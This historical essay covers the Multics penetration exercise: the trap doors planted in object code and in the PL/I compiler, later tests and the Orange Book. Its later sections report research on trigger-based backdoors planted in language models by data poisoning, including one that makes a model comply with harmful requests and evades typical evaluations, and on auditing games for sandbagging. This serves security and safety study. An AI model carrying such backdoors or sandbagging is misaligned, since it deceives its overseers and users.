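Multics required the processor to check every reference, the supervisor to validate every argument from an outer ring, and master-mode code to stay in ring 0. The main flaws occurred where one of these rules, or an assumption that other code depended on, did not hold. Most came from later changes made for ordinary reasons. Engineers modified a processor, developers wanted faster fault handling, language designers needed a register, and Honeywell brought out a new machine. The exception was the flaw in the argument validator, whose author seems to have missed a case.

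The Multics developers at MIT came to much the same view. In *Repaired Security Bugs in Multics*, Saltzer (1973) wrote that he had begun to list every known way around the system's protection and would publish each one only after its repair. In *Some Multics Security Holes Which Were Closed by 6180 Hardware*, Saltzer, Janson and Hunt (1974) wrote that no security problem yet discovered had required a change to the overall design. They traced all the problems to errors in detailed design or implementation. In a companion note of the same date, *Some Recently Repaired Security Holes of Multics*, Saltzer and Hunt (1974) added that the repairs had been "conceptually simple readjustments".

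Saltzer had helped create the design he was defending, so his word alone would not settle the matter. Karger and Schell's findings are stronger evidence, because they had every reason to find deep faults but also traced the hardware bypass and the validator error to poor implementation of sound ideas. Still, both groups could reach this conclusion only about the flaws they had found. The Air Force team started from the hypothesis that the design was sound and looked for exceptions to its rules, and such a search is not very likely to find a mistake in the rules themselves.

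All of these flaws were errors of logic. Karger and Schell called the execute-instruction bypass "algorithmic", in contrast to the random component failures that the subverter was written to catch. The repairs were equally consistent. After MIT's programmers added their test to the validator, the self-advancing pointer failed there every time, for every user.

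## The hidden trap door and tests with faults planted in AI models

Karger and Schell noted in 1974 that an intruder who relies on existing flaws always risks being shut out when the maintenance staff fix one, and then has to look for another. A careful intruder would instead use a flaw once, to plant a trap door, and enter through the trap door from then on.

The team planted trap doors in the software for both Multics processors to test whether quality assurance would catch them and whether Honeywell would ship them to customers. In this test, unlike in the search for existing flaws, the team knew exactly what there was to find.

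### The keyed trap door on the 645

The trap door on the 645 was a small change to a supervisor routine called check$device_name. Programs normally passed this routine three arguments, the last of which was an error code. The altered routine did its usual work, then compared the 72 bits of memory after the error code with a password built into the routine. The password kept users from setting off the trap door by accident. If the bits matched, the routine copied one word of memory from any address the caller chose to any other. Because the routine ran in ring 0, the caller could read or change any word in ring 0.

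The team changed the object code, the binary form of a program that the processor runs, but not the source code. A programmer who read the source or a printed listing would have seen nothing odd. Karger and Schell wrote that only a bit-by-bit comparison of the object code with the compiler's listing would reveal such a change. The team used tools they already had to forge an identity on the project that maintained the system libraries, alter the library copies of the routine, and reset the modification dates. The trap door took effect at the system's next ordinary tape generation.

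Recompiling a routine removes a trap door planted only in its object code. The team had first put the trap door in a different routine, then noticed that the developers were about to modify and recompile that routine for version 18.0 of the system. So they moved it to check$device_name just before the new version went in. When the team briefed Honeywell in the spring of 1973, the company recompiled check$device_name so that the trap door would not reach other sites.

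That ended the experiment on the 645 early. Nobody at MIT seems to have noticed the trap door before the briefing, but Karger and Schell do not say how long it was in place or whether anyone ran a check that could have caught it.

In *Computer Security*, an article for an Air Force journal, Schell (1979) made a much stronger claim. He described a password-protected trap door of fewer than ten instructions out of 100,000, and wrote that the manufacturer could not find it despite knowing that it existed and how it worked. He added that the manufacturer had automatically distributed it to every Multics installation. This conflicts with the 1974 report, in which Honeywell removed the keyed trap door before distribution. Schell probably conflated the two trap doors, and the earlier account is more reliable on the sequence of events. The manufacturer may still have searched for the trap door on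 the 6180 and failed to find it, but Schell's article is the only source for this.

### The change that Honeywell shipped

To find out whether a trap door would be distributed to customers, the team added a disabled one to the 6180 software on the development machine at MIT. They put it in the routine that sets a segment's ring brackets, which determine the rings from which a program may use the segment. A working trap door there could have given an ordinary user the supervisor's privileges. Honeywell shipped the software to its 6180 customers, and the team confirmed that the trap door had reached the Data Services Center in the Pentagon.

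Karger and Schell hinted at the trap door in their 1974 report. They wrote that the software sent to all Honeywell 6180 installations included "a change which could have included a trap door", but they did not name the routine. The passage gave readers at Honeywell and at customers' sites a reason to look, yet by Karger and Schell's account, roughly another year passed before anyone found the trap door.

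The surviving accounts differ on how that happened. In 2002, Karger and Schell wrote that General Motors was conducting an intensive security audit of its Multics system when the trap door returned an anomalous error. People who worked at the site remember it differently in recollections published on Multicians, a website about the history of Multics. Harry Quackenboss recalls learning about the patch after someone from Honeywell's Multics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, telephoned and asked him to try a command that set a segment's ring brackets to 8, 8 and 8. Rings were numbered 0 to 7, so the command should have failed. As Quackenboss remembers it, the patch reported that it had moved the segment into ring 0 but did not actually move it.

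Quackenboss does not mention an audit, and he says his memory of who called is fuzzy. Both versions could be true if an audit turned up the first odd result and Honeywell then telephoned to check it, but no one says this happened. The experiment supports customers' audits if General Motors found the trap door unaided, but if Honeywell's developers had already tracked it down, the customer only confirmed it.

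Van Vleck writes on his page that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180 Multics, although by its last update, in October 2002, the page listed the paper in which Karger and Schell describe one. Taken literally, his claim is wrong. The men who planted the change say that someone found it, and staff at General Motors, who had no part in the exercise, remember having to deal with it. Van Vleck may have meant a working back door, which this one was not. In that case his claim is true, but it is no evidence that Multics staff would have caught a working one.

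In another recollection on Multicians, Fred Zemmin says that managers at General Motors became agitated when a published article described the planted bug. His team reassured them that the bug was in the supervisor's source code, which General Motors never used because it built its system from the object files. But the trap doors in the 1974 report were changes to object files. If the one on the 6180 was too, his team had misjudged the exposure, because General Motors was building from the files that contained the trap door.

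The experiment showed that unauthorised code could pass through the manufacturer's own distribution process and reach the Pentagon. It is much weaker evidence of how long a trap door would typically last, because it was a single case and the trap door was probably easy to find. None of the accounts mentions a password on the 6180 change, and if Quackenboss's memory is right, a tester who routinely tried out-of-range values might have found it by accident.

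### Why running a system does not reveal a keyed fault

The 72-bit password on the 645 was a different matter. Suppose a tester knows which routine to call and where to put the password, and tries a million different passwords a second without repeating any. On average the tester will go through half of them before hitting the right one:

- There are 2^72 possible passwords, or about 4.7 × 10^21.
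- Half of that is about 2.4 × 10^21.
- At a million a second, this takes about 2.4 × 10^15 seconds, or 75 million years.

A thousand machines working in parallel would bring the average down to 75,000 years. The tester also can't get gradually closer, because a password with 71 correct bits has the same effect as one with none. Reasoning can't lead a person to a random number, but it could lead them to the flaws that the team exploited elsewhere in Multics, because the conditions for those flaws followed from the way the supervisor worked.

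In 2002, Karger and Schell wrote that quality-assurance testing and authorised hacking were "utterly useless" for detecting malicious software with a trigger that the testers do not know. They accepted in a footnote that penetration testing can identify some classes of vulnerability for repair, and Karger was himself working in an ethical hacking laboratory at IBM. As in 1974, they objected to what people infer when a team finds nothing. Such tests were commonly treated as proof of adequate security, and the two men cited a proposal to have student hackers test computerised voting systems.

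The arithmetic supports calling authorised hackers "utterly useless" only when they test by running the system. A team that can read the object code does not have to guess the password, because it can look for the instructions that check for it. Authorised hackers often do read code, as the Multics team did, so the description is too strong. Even so, reading code does not guarantee finding a trap door. The one in Multics was a handful of instructions in a very large supervisor, and a reader who relied on the source listings would have missed it because it was only in the object code.

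Commercial software provides some further evidence. Karger and Schell point to "Easter eggs", concealed code that does something humorous when a user enters the right sequence. Developers usually add them without their managers' permission, and many have passed through quality assurance and reached customers. This suggests that the Multics result was not due to chance. The detection rate is unknown, however, because the public never hears about the Easter eggs that testers caught.

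### The trap door in the compiler

To guard against changes to object code, the Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to deliver the Multics source code so that the Air Force could recompile the whole system itself. In their 1974 report, Karger and Schell warned that this might help an intruder who had also altered the source, because the Air Force would then compile the alteration into the new system.

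They then described something worse, which would leave the supervisor's source clean. Most of the supervisor was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An intruder could therefore plant a trap door in the compiler, which would work as follows:

1. The compiler recognises when it is compiling a ring 0 routine.
2. It adds a trap door to the object code of that routine and leaves it out of the printed listing.
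3. It also recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself, and adds the whole mechanism to the new compiler.

Once the compiler had been altered, recompiling everything from clean source would not help, because the customer would be using that compiler. Karger and Schell do not report carrying out this attack, but they estimated its cost at perhaps five times that of their other attacks. For comparison, five times the labour on the trap door they did plant would be 90 man-hours.

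Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, put a self-inserting trap door into the compiler of an early version of Unix and described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. According to Karger and Schell, the document was their report. They sent Thompson a new copy, and he corrected the citation when the lecture was reprinted. Van Vleck quotes Thompson's moral, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and accepts that it applied to the Pentagon's Multics. He writes that having all the source gave some extra assurance, but that the Air Force would have had to write its own compiler from scratch to rule out an altered one.

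The compiler trap door makes detection harder because it does not appear in the source code. Reviewers could read and understand every line and correctly find nothing wrong. They would also have to examine the compiler's binary, or obtain a compiler that the intruder had never been able to alter.

### Triggers planted in language models

Karger and Schell also imagined a trap door that worked through the keyboard. An agent could alter the software that handled terminals so that typing one very unlikely string would give access to the whole machine, while anyone who typed normally would notice nothing. This was their reply to people who believed that a closed query system, where users could ask questions but not write programs, would be safe from penetration.

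Researchers now plant similar trap doors, called backdoors, in language models. A backdoor makes the model behave differently when a particular trigger, such as a phrase, appears in the prompt. The model learns this association from examples planted in its training data, a technique called data poisoning, rather than from code that checks for the phrase. Data poisoning is a practical worry because developers take much of their training data from the public web, where strangers can edit pages.

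By 2024, researchers had planted backdoors at several stages of training. In experiments on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, they generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used 0.1 per cent in 2024. Under this assumption, large models seemed harder to attack, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to insert a lot of material to reach even a tiny percentage.

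Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The amount of training text was proportional to the model's size, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only meant to produce gibberish when it saw the trigger.

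The researchers compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of text that each model wrote with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every size of model.

So the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and were just as easy to poison. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. To reach Zhang and colleagues' 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

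Gibberish is easy to measure, but most attackers would want something else, so Souly and colleagues also tried other behaviours. They trained a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They also poisoned the later training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, so that it would comply with them when the trigger was present. In both cases, the absolute number of poisoned examples was again the main factor.

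Some of these tests used phrases that resembled the trigger. The poisoned models mostly behaved normally when given these phrases, as they did with no trigger at all. This is the closest match to the Multics password. A tester who tries something similar to the trigger gets no hint of being close, and there are far too many possible phrases to search blindly. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason.

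The comparison is weaker for removal. Recompiling check$device_name removed the Multics trap door in one step. When Souly and colleagues continued training their German-switching models on clean text, the trigger slowly became less effective. The decline differed across the three cases they tried, and they declined to draw a general rule from so few. A planted trigger can therefore work almost every time, like a logical flaw, yet fade gradually with further training, like a statistical one. AI models also have no equivalent of the compiler listing, no readable text that shows what their parameters should be. A developer could retrain from the beginning, but if the poisoned documents were still in the data, the new model would learn the trigger again, much as recompiling altered source code reproduces the alteration.

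These experiments covered models of up to 13 billion parameters. They are good evidence that planting a trigger takes few resources at that scale. The results showed no trend with model size, which is a reason to worry about larger models, though none were tested. The experiments are weaker evidence about detection, because all the scores relied on knowing the trigger in advance.

### Scoring a search for planted faults

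An auditing game tests how well auditors can detect faults in models. One team plants a fault in some of a set of models. A second team tries to identify the faulty models without knowing what triggers the fault. The clean models matter as much as the faulty ones, because without them an auditor who flagged every model would get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that perform below their real ability on a test.

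The result of such a game depends heavily on what the auditors may look at. On Multics, someone with only a terminal faced the 75 million years, but someone with the object code and a trustworthy compiler could have recompiled a routine and compared the two versions. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model has to guess the trigger, while one who can search the training data can look for the poisoned documents that contain it. If the second auditor succeeds, that is no reason to trust an outside red team that can only send prompts.

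Planted faults are useful mainly because somebody knows the right answer. Ordinary red-teaming produces a list of the problems a team found but no way of telling what it missed. If a developer plants ten faults and the auditors find five, their detection rate is 50 per cent. That rate can also be used to estimate how many unplanted faults remain, but only if those are exactly as hard to find as the planted ones. On that assumption, if the same auditors also find three unplanted faults, there were probably about six to begin with, and about three remain.

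Multics is a warning against assuming that planted faults resemble accidental ones. Karger and Schell estimated that it took one man-hour to identify the flaw in the argument validator, which its author had left by accident. The change they deliberately made to the 6180 software lasted until about a year after they hinted at it in print. The comparison is rough, because experts were deliberately hunting for the first fault and it is not clear that anybody was hunting for the second. Still, the two kinds of fault differ, since nobody protects an accidental fault with a password or chooses where to hide it.

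An accidental fault in an AI model could be easier or harder to find than a planted one. A fault that arises unintentionally in training may be triggered by many ordinary prompts, which would make it easier to run into than one that needs a secret phrase. But it may also be harder to recognise. In an auditing game, the auditors know there may be a specific planted behaviour to find, and the team that planted it can confirm when they have found it. Nobody can say in advance what an accidental fault will look like, and auditors may see it and take it for a harmless quirk.

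Planted faults are a much better guide to sabotage, because a saboteur's faults are also planted. A spy who wanted a way into Multics would have done roughly what the Air Force team did, and someone who wanted to corrupt a language model through its training data might do roughly what Souly and colleagues did. Even then, a detection rate from an auditing game holds only for triggers like the ones the planting team thought of, and a real saboteur could study the audit and choose another kind.

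## Later tests of Multics and the exercise's effect on security practice

In September 1973, Honeywell falsely announced that the Air Force had "certified" Multics. According to Karger and Schell, Honeywell's contract for improving the system's security required clearance before any such announcement, and the company had not obtained it. In February 1974, the developers at MIT were still circulating a list of 22 security holes that nobody had fully fixed.

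### Holes still open in 1974

The list was the sixth edition of Saltzer's catalogue of known holes and replaced the fifth, dated February 1973. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer and Hunt, 1974) covered every verified problem still in the standard MIT system. Saltzer and Hunt addressed it to 19 people, including Schell, and labelled each copy with its owner's name. Saltzer explained that if the list stayed private, the developers could repair the holes on a schedule instead of in a crash project.

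Nine of the holes only let a user deny service to others. For example, anyone could submit so many background jobs that other people's jobs had to wait indefinitely. The other 13 let a user, at least in some circumstances, see or change something without permission.

Some of the entries concerned weaknesses that the Air Force team had used or that the new hardware should have removed:

- **Gates into ring 0.** On the 6180, the team had found that nobody set the limit that keeps callers to a gate's official entry points. The developers now set it on the supervisor's own gates, but by an improvised method that did not work for gates that users wrote.
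- **Modification dates.** Users could still call the routine that the team had used to hide its changes to system files.
- **Pointers from outer rings.** An old compiler had produced more than 20 per cent of the ring 0 procedures. Its code could copy a pointer without preserving the ring number that the 6180's hardware needed for its check, so the check could pass when it should have failed.

Several repairs prevented accidents but not deliberate attacks. For example, a program could send so many messages to other programs that it filled a system table and crashed Multics. The developers added a limit that prevented the usual accidents, but Saltzer and Hunt warned that a determined attacker could still exploit the underlying weakness. In 1965, the designers had likewise promised protection against mistakes and casual snooping but not against a spy.

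Saltzer's covering memo described all the holes as "relatively simple implementation goofs or localized design slip-ups". The linker entry fits this description least well. The linker, which connects a program to the subroutines it calls, ran in ring 0 and had to interpret data from the user's program. Malformed data could send it into an endless loop.

The developers had fixed every case they knew of but could not be sure there were no more, and they described the situation as a "battle of wits" with the attacker. They therefore planned to move the linker out of ring 0 so that errors in it would do less damage. Even people who thought the design was sound could see that parts of it would keep producing holes.

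A 1973 audit of the supervisor supported the same conclusion. According to Van Vleck, who cites an MIT progress report, researchers searched the code for time-of-check to time-of-use errors, the kind that the Air Force team had exploited in the argument validator. They found many, and at least eight were exploitable. The fix made the supervisor copy its arguments before using them. The audit suggests that the Air Force team was not just lucky to identify one such error in only about an hour.

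### The penetration test of 1984

The next major attack on Multics was part of an official evaluation. The Defense Department set up a centre in 1981 to rate the security of commercial computer systems, and the centre began evaluating Multics in December 1982. The evaluators included government employees and contractors, some of them from MITRE. Deborah Downs of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit contractor, led the penetration testing, which ran from February to July 1984.

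The team used the flaw hypothesis method, in which testers list suspected flaws, check them and generalise from the ones they confirm. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report of Honeywell Multics MR11.0* (1986) describes how this worked:

1. Team members read accounts of earlier penetrations. They also noted suspicious areas while they learned the system and tested its ordinary functions.
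2. They met to propose possible flaws, came up with about 75, and recorded them on forms.
3. They rated each one for how likely it was that an attacker could exploit it and how easy it would be to check.
4. They started with the flaws that seemed likely to exist and easy to test, and investigated them by analysing the source code.
5. They added new hypotheses as the results suggested them.

By the end they had 106 hypotheses. They explored 84 and confirmed 70 as flaws. Three quarters of these were not exploitable in any meaningful way. All 70 were implementation errors, mostly simple programming mistakes, and Honeywell corrected the non-trivial ones.

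These figures include the failures, which Karger and Schell did not count in 1974. Only 14 of the 84 suspicions proved unfounded. If the 22 unexplored hypotheses had proved right as often, they would have yielded about 18 more flaws. The true number was probably lower, because the team explored the most promising hypotheses first. Neither figure covers flaws that nobody on the team thought of.

Olin Sibert, a consultant who had taught the evaluators how Multics worked internally, gives another account on Van Vleck's page. Sibert expected to find no serious flaws, and most of the team agreed. They spent a day at MITRE proposing hypotheses. That evening Sibert wrote an attack that disguised a false directory entry as the path name of a link, a field in which users could store up to 168 characters. The supervisor accepted the entry, which gave Sibert a gate into ring 0.

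The team went on to find five flaws that gave an attacker control of the whole system. Sibert remembers one other in detail. A supervisor routine took a ring number from the caller and checked whether it was too low, but not whether it was too high. The routine then used the number as a position in a table, so a large enough number made it write past the table's end.

### Where the two accounts differ

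The National Computer Security Center's account of the testing does not mention any flaw that gave full control. The Center's policy of giving detailed vulnerability analyses only to the vendor and to government staff who needed them easily explains the omission. The figure of five comes only from Sibert, who was recalling events decades later but had no obvious reason to exaggerate a failure to foresee the flaws.

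Sibert also remembers far fewer flaws, about a dozen minor ones besides the five. The two counts may not conflict, because Sibert may be counting only the flaws that an attacker could have used, which were a quarter of the 70, or 17 or 18. The official total is more reliable because the team recorded its hypotheses as it worked.

Accounts differ on whether the repairs were retested. The Center's rules required retesting, and its report states that an examination of the corrections found no new problems. Sibert does not recall any deliberate retesting and says that most of the fixes were too simple to need it. Both could be right if the evaluators read the corrected code without running the attacks again. In that case, the evidence that the repairs worked was weaker than retesting would have provided.

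### Had Multics become harder to break into?

Sibert estimates that the team spent one to two person-years looking for flaws. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 400 to 800 hours for each of the five flaws that gave full control. Karger and Schell put the work on their four hardware and software flaws on the 645 at 194 man-hours, or about 49 hours each. By these figures, a serious flaw took 8 to 16 times as many hours in 1984 as in the earlier test.

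This suggests that Multics had improved, but the figures measure different things. Sibert's estimate covers the whole search, while Karger and Schell left out the time they spent on suspicions that came to nothing. The aims also differed. The Air Force team wanted one weakness of each kind and could take the easiest, whereas the evaluators were supposed to find every flaw, and flaws take more work to find once the easy ones are gone.

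Sibert wrote a working attack on the first evening, and a spy needs only one way in. The evaluators had trained for the job and Sibert already knew the system well, so the attack took more effort than one evening suggests, but Karger and Schell had been experts as well. Multics was probably much harder to search exhaustively for flaws in 1984 than in 1973, but there is little evidence that it was much harder for an expert with the source code to break into once.

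Sibert says that Honeywell redesigned much of its development process to prevent another test from succeeding. Gary Dixon, who later reviewed security changes for the company, recalls that each change went through a separate audit and a set of regression tests before release. He does not remember any significant security problems in later versions. However, nobody seems to have repeated the 1984 test on those versions, so his recollection is weak evidence that the problems were gone.

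### What the exercise changed in Multics

Ring hardware was the largest improvement in Multics security during the 1970s, but the exercise did not cause it. According to the National Computer Security Center, the new processor was already under development when Honeywell took over General Electric's computer business, before the Air Force team started work.

The Center also claims that every problem in the 1974 report was directly related to the lack of ring hardware. This is wrong about the flaw in the execute instruction, which came from a modification to the processor. The new hardware also did not eliminate errors in checking arguments. It could verify that a caller had the right to use a pointer, but the caller could change the data after the check. Sibert's team realised in 1984 that the supervisor still had to copy the data in software.

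There is much stronger evidence that the exercise led to the Access Isolation Mechanism, a set of controls that Honeywell added to Multics for the Pentagon. Honeywell had at first declined to work on these security enhancements, which Karger and Schell call the primary outcome of the analysis.

The new controls were mandatory, meaning that ordinary users could not waive them. Under the old access control lists, Jones could give anyone access to a segment that Jones controlled. With the new mechanism, every segment had a classification and every running program had a clearance. MITRE's *A Security Compliance Study of the Air Force Data Services Center* (1976) describes two rules:

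- A program may not read anything classified above its own clearance. If Smith has only a Secret clearance, Smith's programs can't read a Top Secret segment, whatever its access control list allows.
- A program may not write to anything classified below its own clearance. If Jones is working at Top Secret and runs a borrowed program with a hidden function, that program can't copy Jones's data into a Secret segment for Smith to read.

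Mandatory controls reached every customer because the Air Force wanted an ordinary commercial product, which would be cheaper and would benefit from maintenance done for other users. Van Vleck explains that Honeywell included the mechanism in every system and set all users and data to the lowest level, so a company with no use for classifications could ignore it. Karger and Schell think this mattered a great deal because people who wrote applications for Multics had to make them work under the controls, while programmers on other systems often did not know that optional security features existed.

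However, the mechanism did not stop the kind of attack that had justified it. Ring 0 enforced the new rules, so an intruder who could rewrite descriptors could bypass them along with the other access controls. The rules were useful mainly where users were fairly trustworthy and the danger was a leak through carelessness or a borrowed program.

The rules also left indirect ways to pass information. The last entry in MIT's 1974 list describes how two users could communicate by logging in and out, because others could see who was on the system. These routes were later called covert channels. The National Computer Security Center reports that Honeywell found 41 of them in a 1985 analysis, 10 of which could carry more than 100 bits a second. Honeywell closed or slowed those 10.

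In 1976, MITRE compared the features of the Pentagon's system with the Defense Department's rules and found a high degree of compliance, provided that only people with Secret and Top Secret clearances used it. MITRE did not try to break in. It accepted, for example, that nobody could forge a user's identifier, although the Air Force team had done so on the 645.

One tool from the exercise became part of routine operation. MITRE describes a "system subverter" that ran periodically to test the processor's access checks, as the Air Force team's program of that name had done, and alerted the operator if a check failed.

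The Data Services Center eventually had six Multics machines, two of which held information at more than one classification level. Van Vleck writes that every user of the machines that handled classified data had a clearance. The Air Force had originally wanted to serve uncleared users and Top Secret work on the same machine. Multics saved it some duplication but was never used that way.

### Patching or restructuring

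Karger and Schell had recommended going beyond these improvements, concluding that "restructuring is essential" for any system open to uncleared users. Finding and repairing flaws one at a time became known as "penetrate and patch". Schell objected to it, in Van Vleck's summary, because the defender never knows whether an attacker has found a flaw that the testers missed.

Schroeder (1975) gave the fullest version of the argument in *Security Kernel Evaluation for Multics*. A secure system has to block every possible way of doing something unauthorised, and a single flaw can be enough to defeat it. Testing cannot rule out such a flaw, so somebody has to verify by logic that the system meets its specification. The supervisors of the time were too large for anyone to understand in enough detail to do this, but Schroeder thought much of their size was avoidable.

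Schroeder planned to keep Multics's features while shrinking the part that had to be correct, called the security kernel. To decide what belonged in the kernel, he asked whether a mechanism used any data that one user could influence and another could notice. The code that divides memory among users has to be in the kernel, because they all compete for the same memory. A linker can work separately for each user, so a mistake in it would harm only the person whose program triggered it.

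MIT, Honeywell, MITRE and the Air Force worked on the kernel together until August 1976, when Air Force Systems Command ordered all Air Force computer security work to stop. Karger and Schell write that the project had been successful, cheap by military standards and popular with the agencies that would have used it, but they had a stake in it and are not neutral. Van Vleck, who is more cautious, writes that the prototypes looked likely to halve the size of the kernel but would have slowed the system noticeably, and that nobody had the resources to fix this. The changes never became part of the product.

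Ring 0 then appears to have grown. Van Vleck gives about 44,000 lines of code for 1974, and the National Computer Security Center gives about 149,000 for the version it evaluated. The two counts may not cover the same code, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the supervisor was not becoming easier to verify.

The 1984 test supports the criticism of penetrate and patch. The Multics developers had spent a decade making repairs and had searched specifically for timing errors, yet the evaluators found more timing errors and five ways to take over the machine. The test does not show that a restructured Multics would have done better, because nobody built one.

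To show that the approach was practical, Karger and Schell point to later systems, including a security kernel for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers that could run a full commercial operating system. Digital cancelled the product because, according to Van Vleck, too few customers wanted it and adding networking and graphics would have cost too much. The VAX project is therefore good evidence that such a kernel was technically possible, but not that a company could make money from one.

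### The Orange Book's rules for testing

The case for restructuring had more success through a government standard. In August 1983, the Defense Department published its criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, and reissued them in December 1985. Schell was deputy director of the centre that produced them. The book had four divisions, from D for minimal protection to A for formally verified designs, and split most divisions into classes.

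Its wording on penetration became stricter from class to class:

- **C1:** testers had to make sure there was no obvious way around the protection.
- **C2:** they also had to look for obvious flaws that would expose one user's resources, or the system's audit and password data, to another.
- **B1:** a team that thoroughly understood the system had to analyse its design documents, source code and object code, with the aim of uncovering every flaw that would give unauthorised access.
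- **B2:** the system had to be "relatively resistant to penetration".
- **B3:** it had to be "resistant to penetration", with no design flaws, no more than a few correctable implementation flaws, and reasonable confidence that few remained.
- **A1:** the B3 conditions applied, and tests also had to show that the system matched its formal specification.

A separate guideline set out how much testing the government's evaluators would do:

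| | Division C | Division B | Division A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum team, by computer science degree or equivalent | 2 bachelor's | 2 bachelor's, 1 master's | 1 bachelor's, 2 master's |
| Members who had already tested another system | None required | At least 1 | At least 2 |
| Attacks designed by the team | At least 5 | At least 15 | At least 25 |
| Duration | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
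| Hands-on time | At least 20 hours | At least 30 hours per member | At least 50 hours per member |

The guideline called for testers in every division to know the flaw hypothesis method or an equivalent. It also kept the attackers independent of the manufacturer. *A Guide to Understanding Security Testing and Test Documentation for Trusted Systems* later explained that vendors were responsible for testing that features worked, while a government team did any penetration testing.

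These minimums were low. Three people working 50 hours each, or 150 hours in total, would have met the hands-on requirement for Division A. Karger and Schell reported 257 man-hours for their own exercise, although that figure includes reading code and writing tools. The Orange Book could set low minimums because testing was only one of its requirements. A system also needed a suitable structure, a documented security policy and control over changes to its code, and the higher classes demanded more of each.

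The book's requirement that testers uncover "all" flaws was too demanding, since no team can know that it has found them all. The B3 wording, with its "reasonable confidence" that few flaws remained, was more realistic but did not specify how to measure that confidence.

Multics received a B2 rating in September 1985 despite the five successful takeovers. Sibert says the evaluators never considered these a serious problem, because they were easy to fix. The evaluators worried more about missing features, such as records of successful accesses, because the criteria explicitly required them. Marvin Schaefer, a senior member of the Center, recalls on Van Vleck's page that he and his colleagues had expected a B2 Multics to be penetrated more than once. "Relatively resistant" was therefore a much weaker assurance than a customer might have thought. To reach B3, Honeywell would have had to move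 the unrelated code out of ring 0, as the cancelled kernel project had planned.

The standard also had practical problems. Schaefer wrote in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the evaluation process "made slow look fast in comparison". Earl Boebert, who managed the Multics security work at Honeywell, blames "criteria creep". As attackers improved, evaluators read the same requirements more strictly, so a company that applied later had to pay more for the same rating. The Multics rating did Honeywell little good, because the product was cancelled within a year.

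Steven Lipner managed computer security research at MITRE during the Multics exercise. In a passage from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that Van Vleck quotes, Lipner (2015) finds it hard to call the result anything but a failure if the aim was a rich supply of highly secure systems. He sees a stronger case for success if the aim was to get vendors to include security controls in their products.

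Penetration testing lasted better than the rest of the programme. By 2002, Karger and Schell were complaining that authorised hacking had become one of the most common ways to conclude that a system was secure enough. A company could buy a break-in test without rebuilding its product, so the method spread without the structural requirements that the Orange Book had attached to it.

### How much of this was due to the exercise

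The Multics team was one of several running penetration exercises at about the same time. Saltzer names six organisations in *Ongoing Research and Development on Information Protection*, including IBM's research division, the System Development Corporation and the Central Intelligence Agency. He writes that the usual purpose was to refute premature claims of security. Schroeder based his argument for a kernel on penetrations of several systems, not just Multics.

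The exercise also deserves only limited credit for the idea that systems needed restructuring, because the Anderson panel described the reference monitor and the security kernel in 1972, while the exercise was still in progress. Schell was behind both the panel and the exercise, and the break-ins gave him evidence for a view he already held. That evidence came from the system that was supposed to be the hardest to break into.

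The exercise helped to overcome Honeywell's refusal to add mandatory controls, and the enhanced Multics then became the main worked example for class B2. Karger and Schell also trace a rule in class A1 to their warning about a trap door in the compiler. The rule required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. These claims come from Karger and Schell themselves, who had an interest in showing their own influence, but one of them helped to write the Orange Book and was in a position to know where its rules came from.

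The exercise has no such clear connection to AI red-teaming. The term "red-teaming" comes from military simulations, not from tiger teams. AI developers use authorised attacks, as Project ZARF did, but many other groups contributed to that practice.

AI red-teamers did not adopt the Orange Book's rules either. The Defense Department's 1983 rules specified who should attack an operating system, for how long, what they should look for and what should happen to the flaws they found. Feffer and colleagues found no comparable agreement among the AI red-teaming exercises they surveyed in 2024.

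## What a test can prove about logical and statistical failures

The Multics team collected only one set of statistics, and it came from the subverter, a program that looked for broken components by attempting operations the hardware should have refused. Karger and Schell ran it for 1,100 hours, making one attempt a minute from a list of 22 tests. Fourteen of the tests tried instructions that only master mode allowed. The rest included reading without permission, going past the end of a segment, and running officially illegal instructions. The subverter tried the illegal instructions 2,108 times and ran the most frequent test 3,526 times. The counts for all the tests add up to 69,429, and no component failed.

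Two anomalies turned up. One was an undocumented instruction that seemed only to store the contents of some internal register. The other was the access-check bypass, which required one exact layout of instructions.

The same program had therefore dealt with both a statistical question, how often components fail, and a logical failure. Components break at unpredictable moments, so measuring how often they do takes repeated trials. Repetition didn't help find the bypass, which worked every time its conditions held. Two of the 22 tests came fairly close to it, because they attempted a forbidden read or write through "execute double", a relative of the execute instruction. The subverter ran those two tests 6,211 times, but repeating a layout that doesn't trigger a flaw will never reveal it. The choice of what to test mattered more, and Karger and Schell had deliberately included complicated,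 rarely used forms of instructions because experience had shown that these were prone to error.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no effect on the others. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 per cent:

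(1 − p)^n = 0.05

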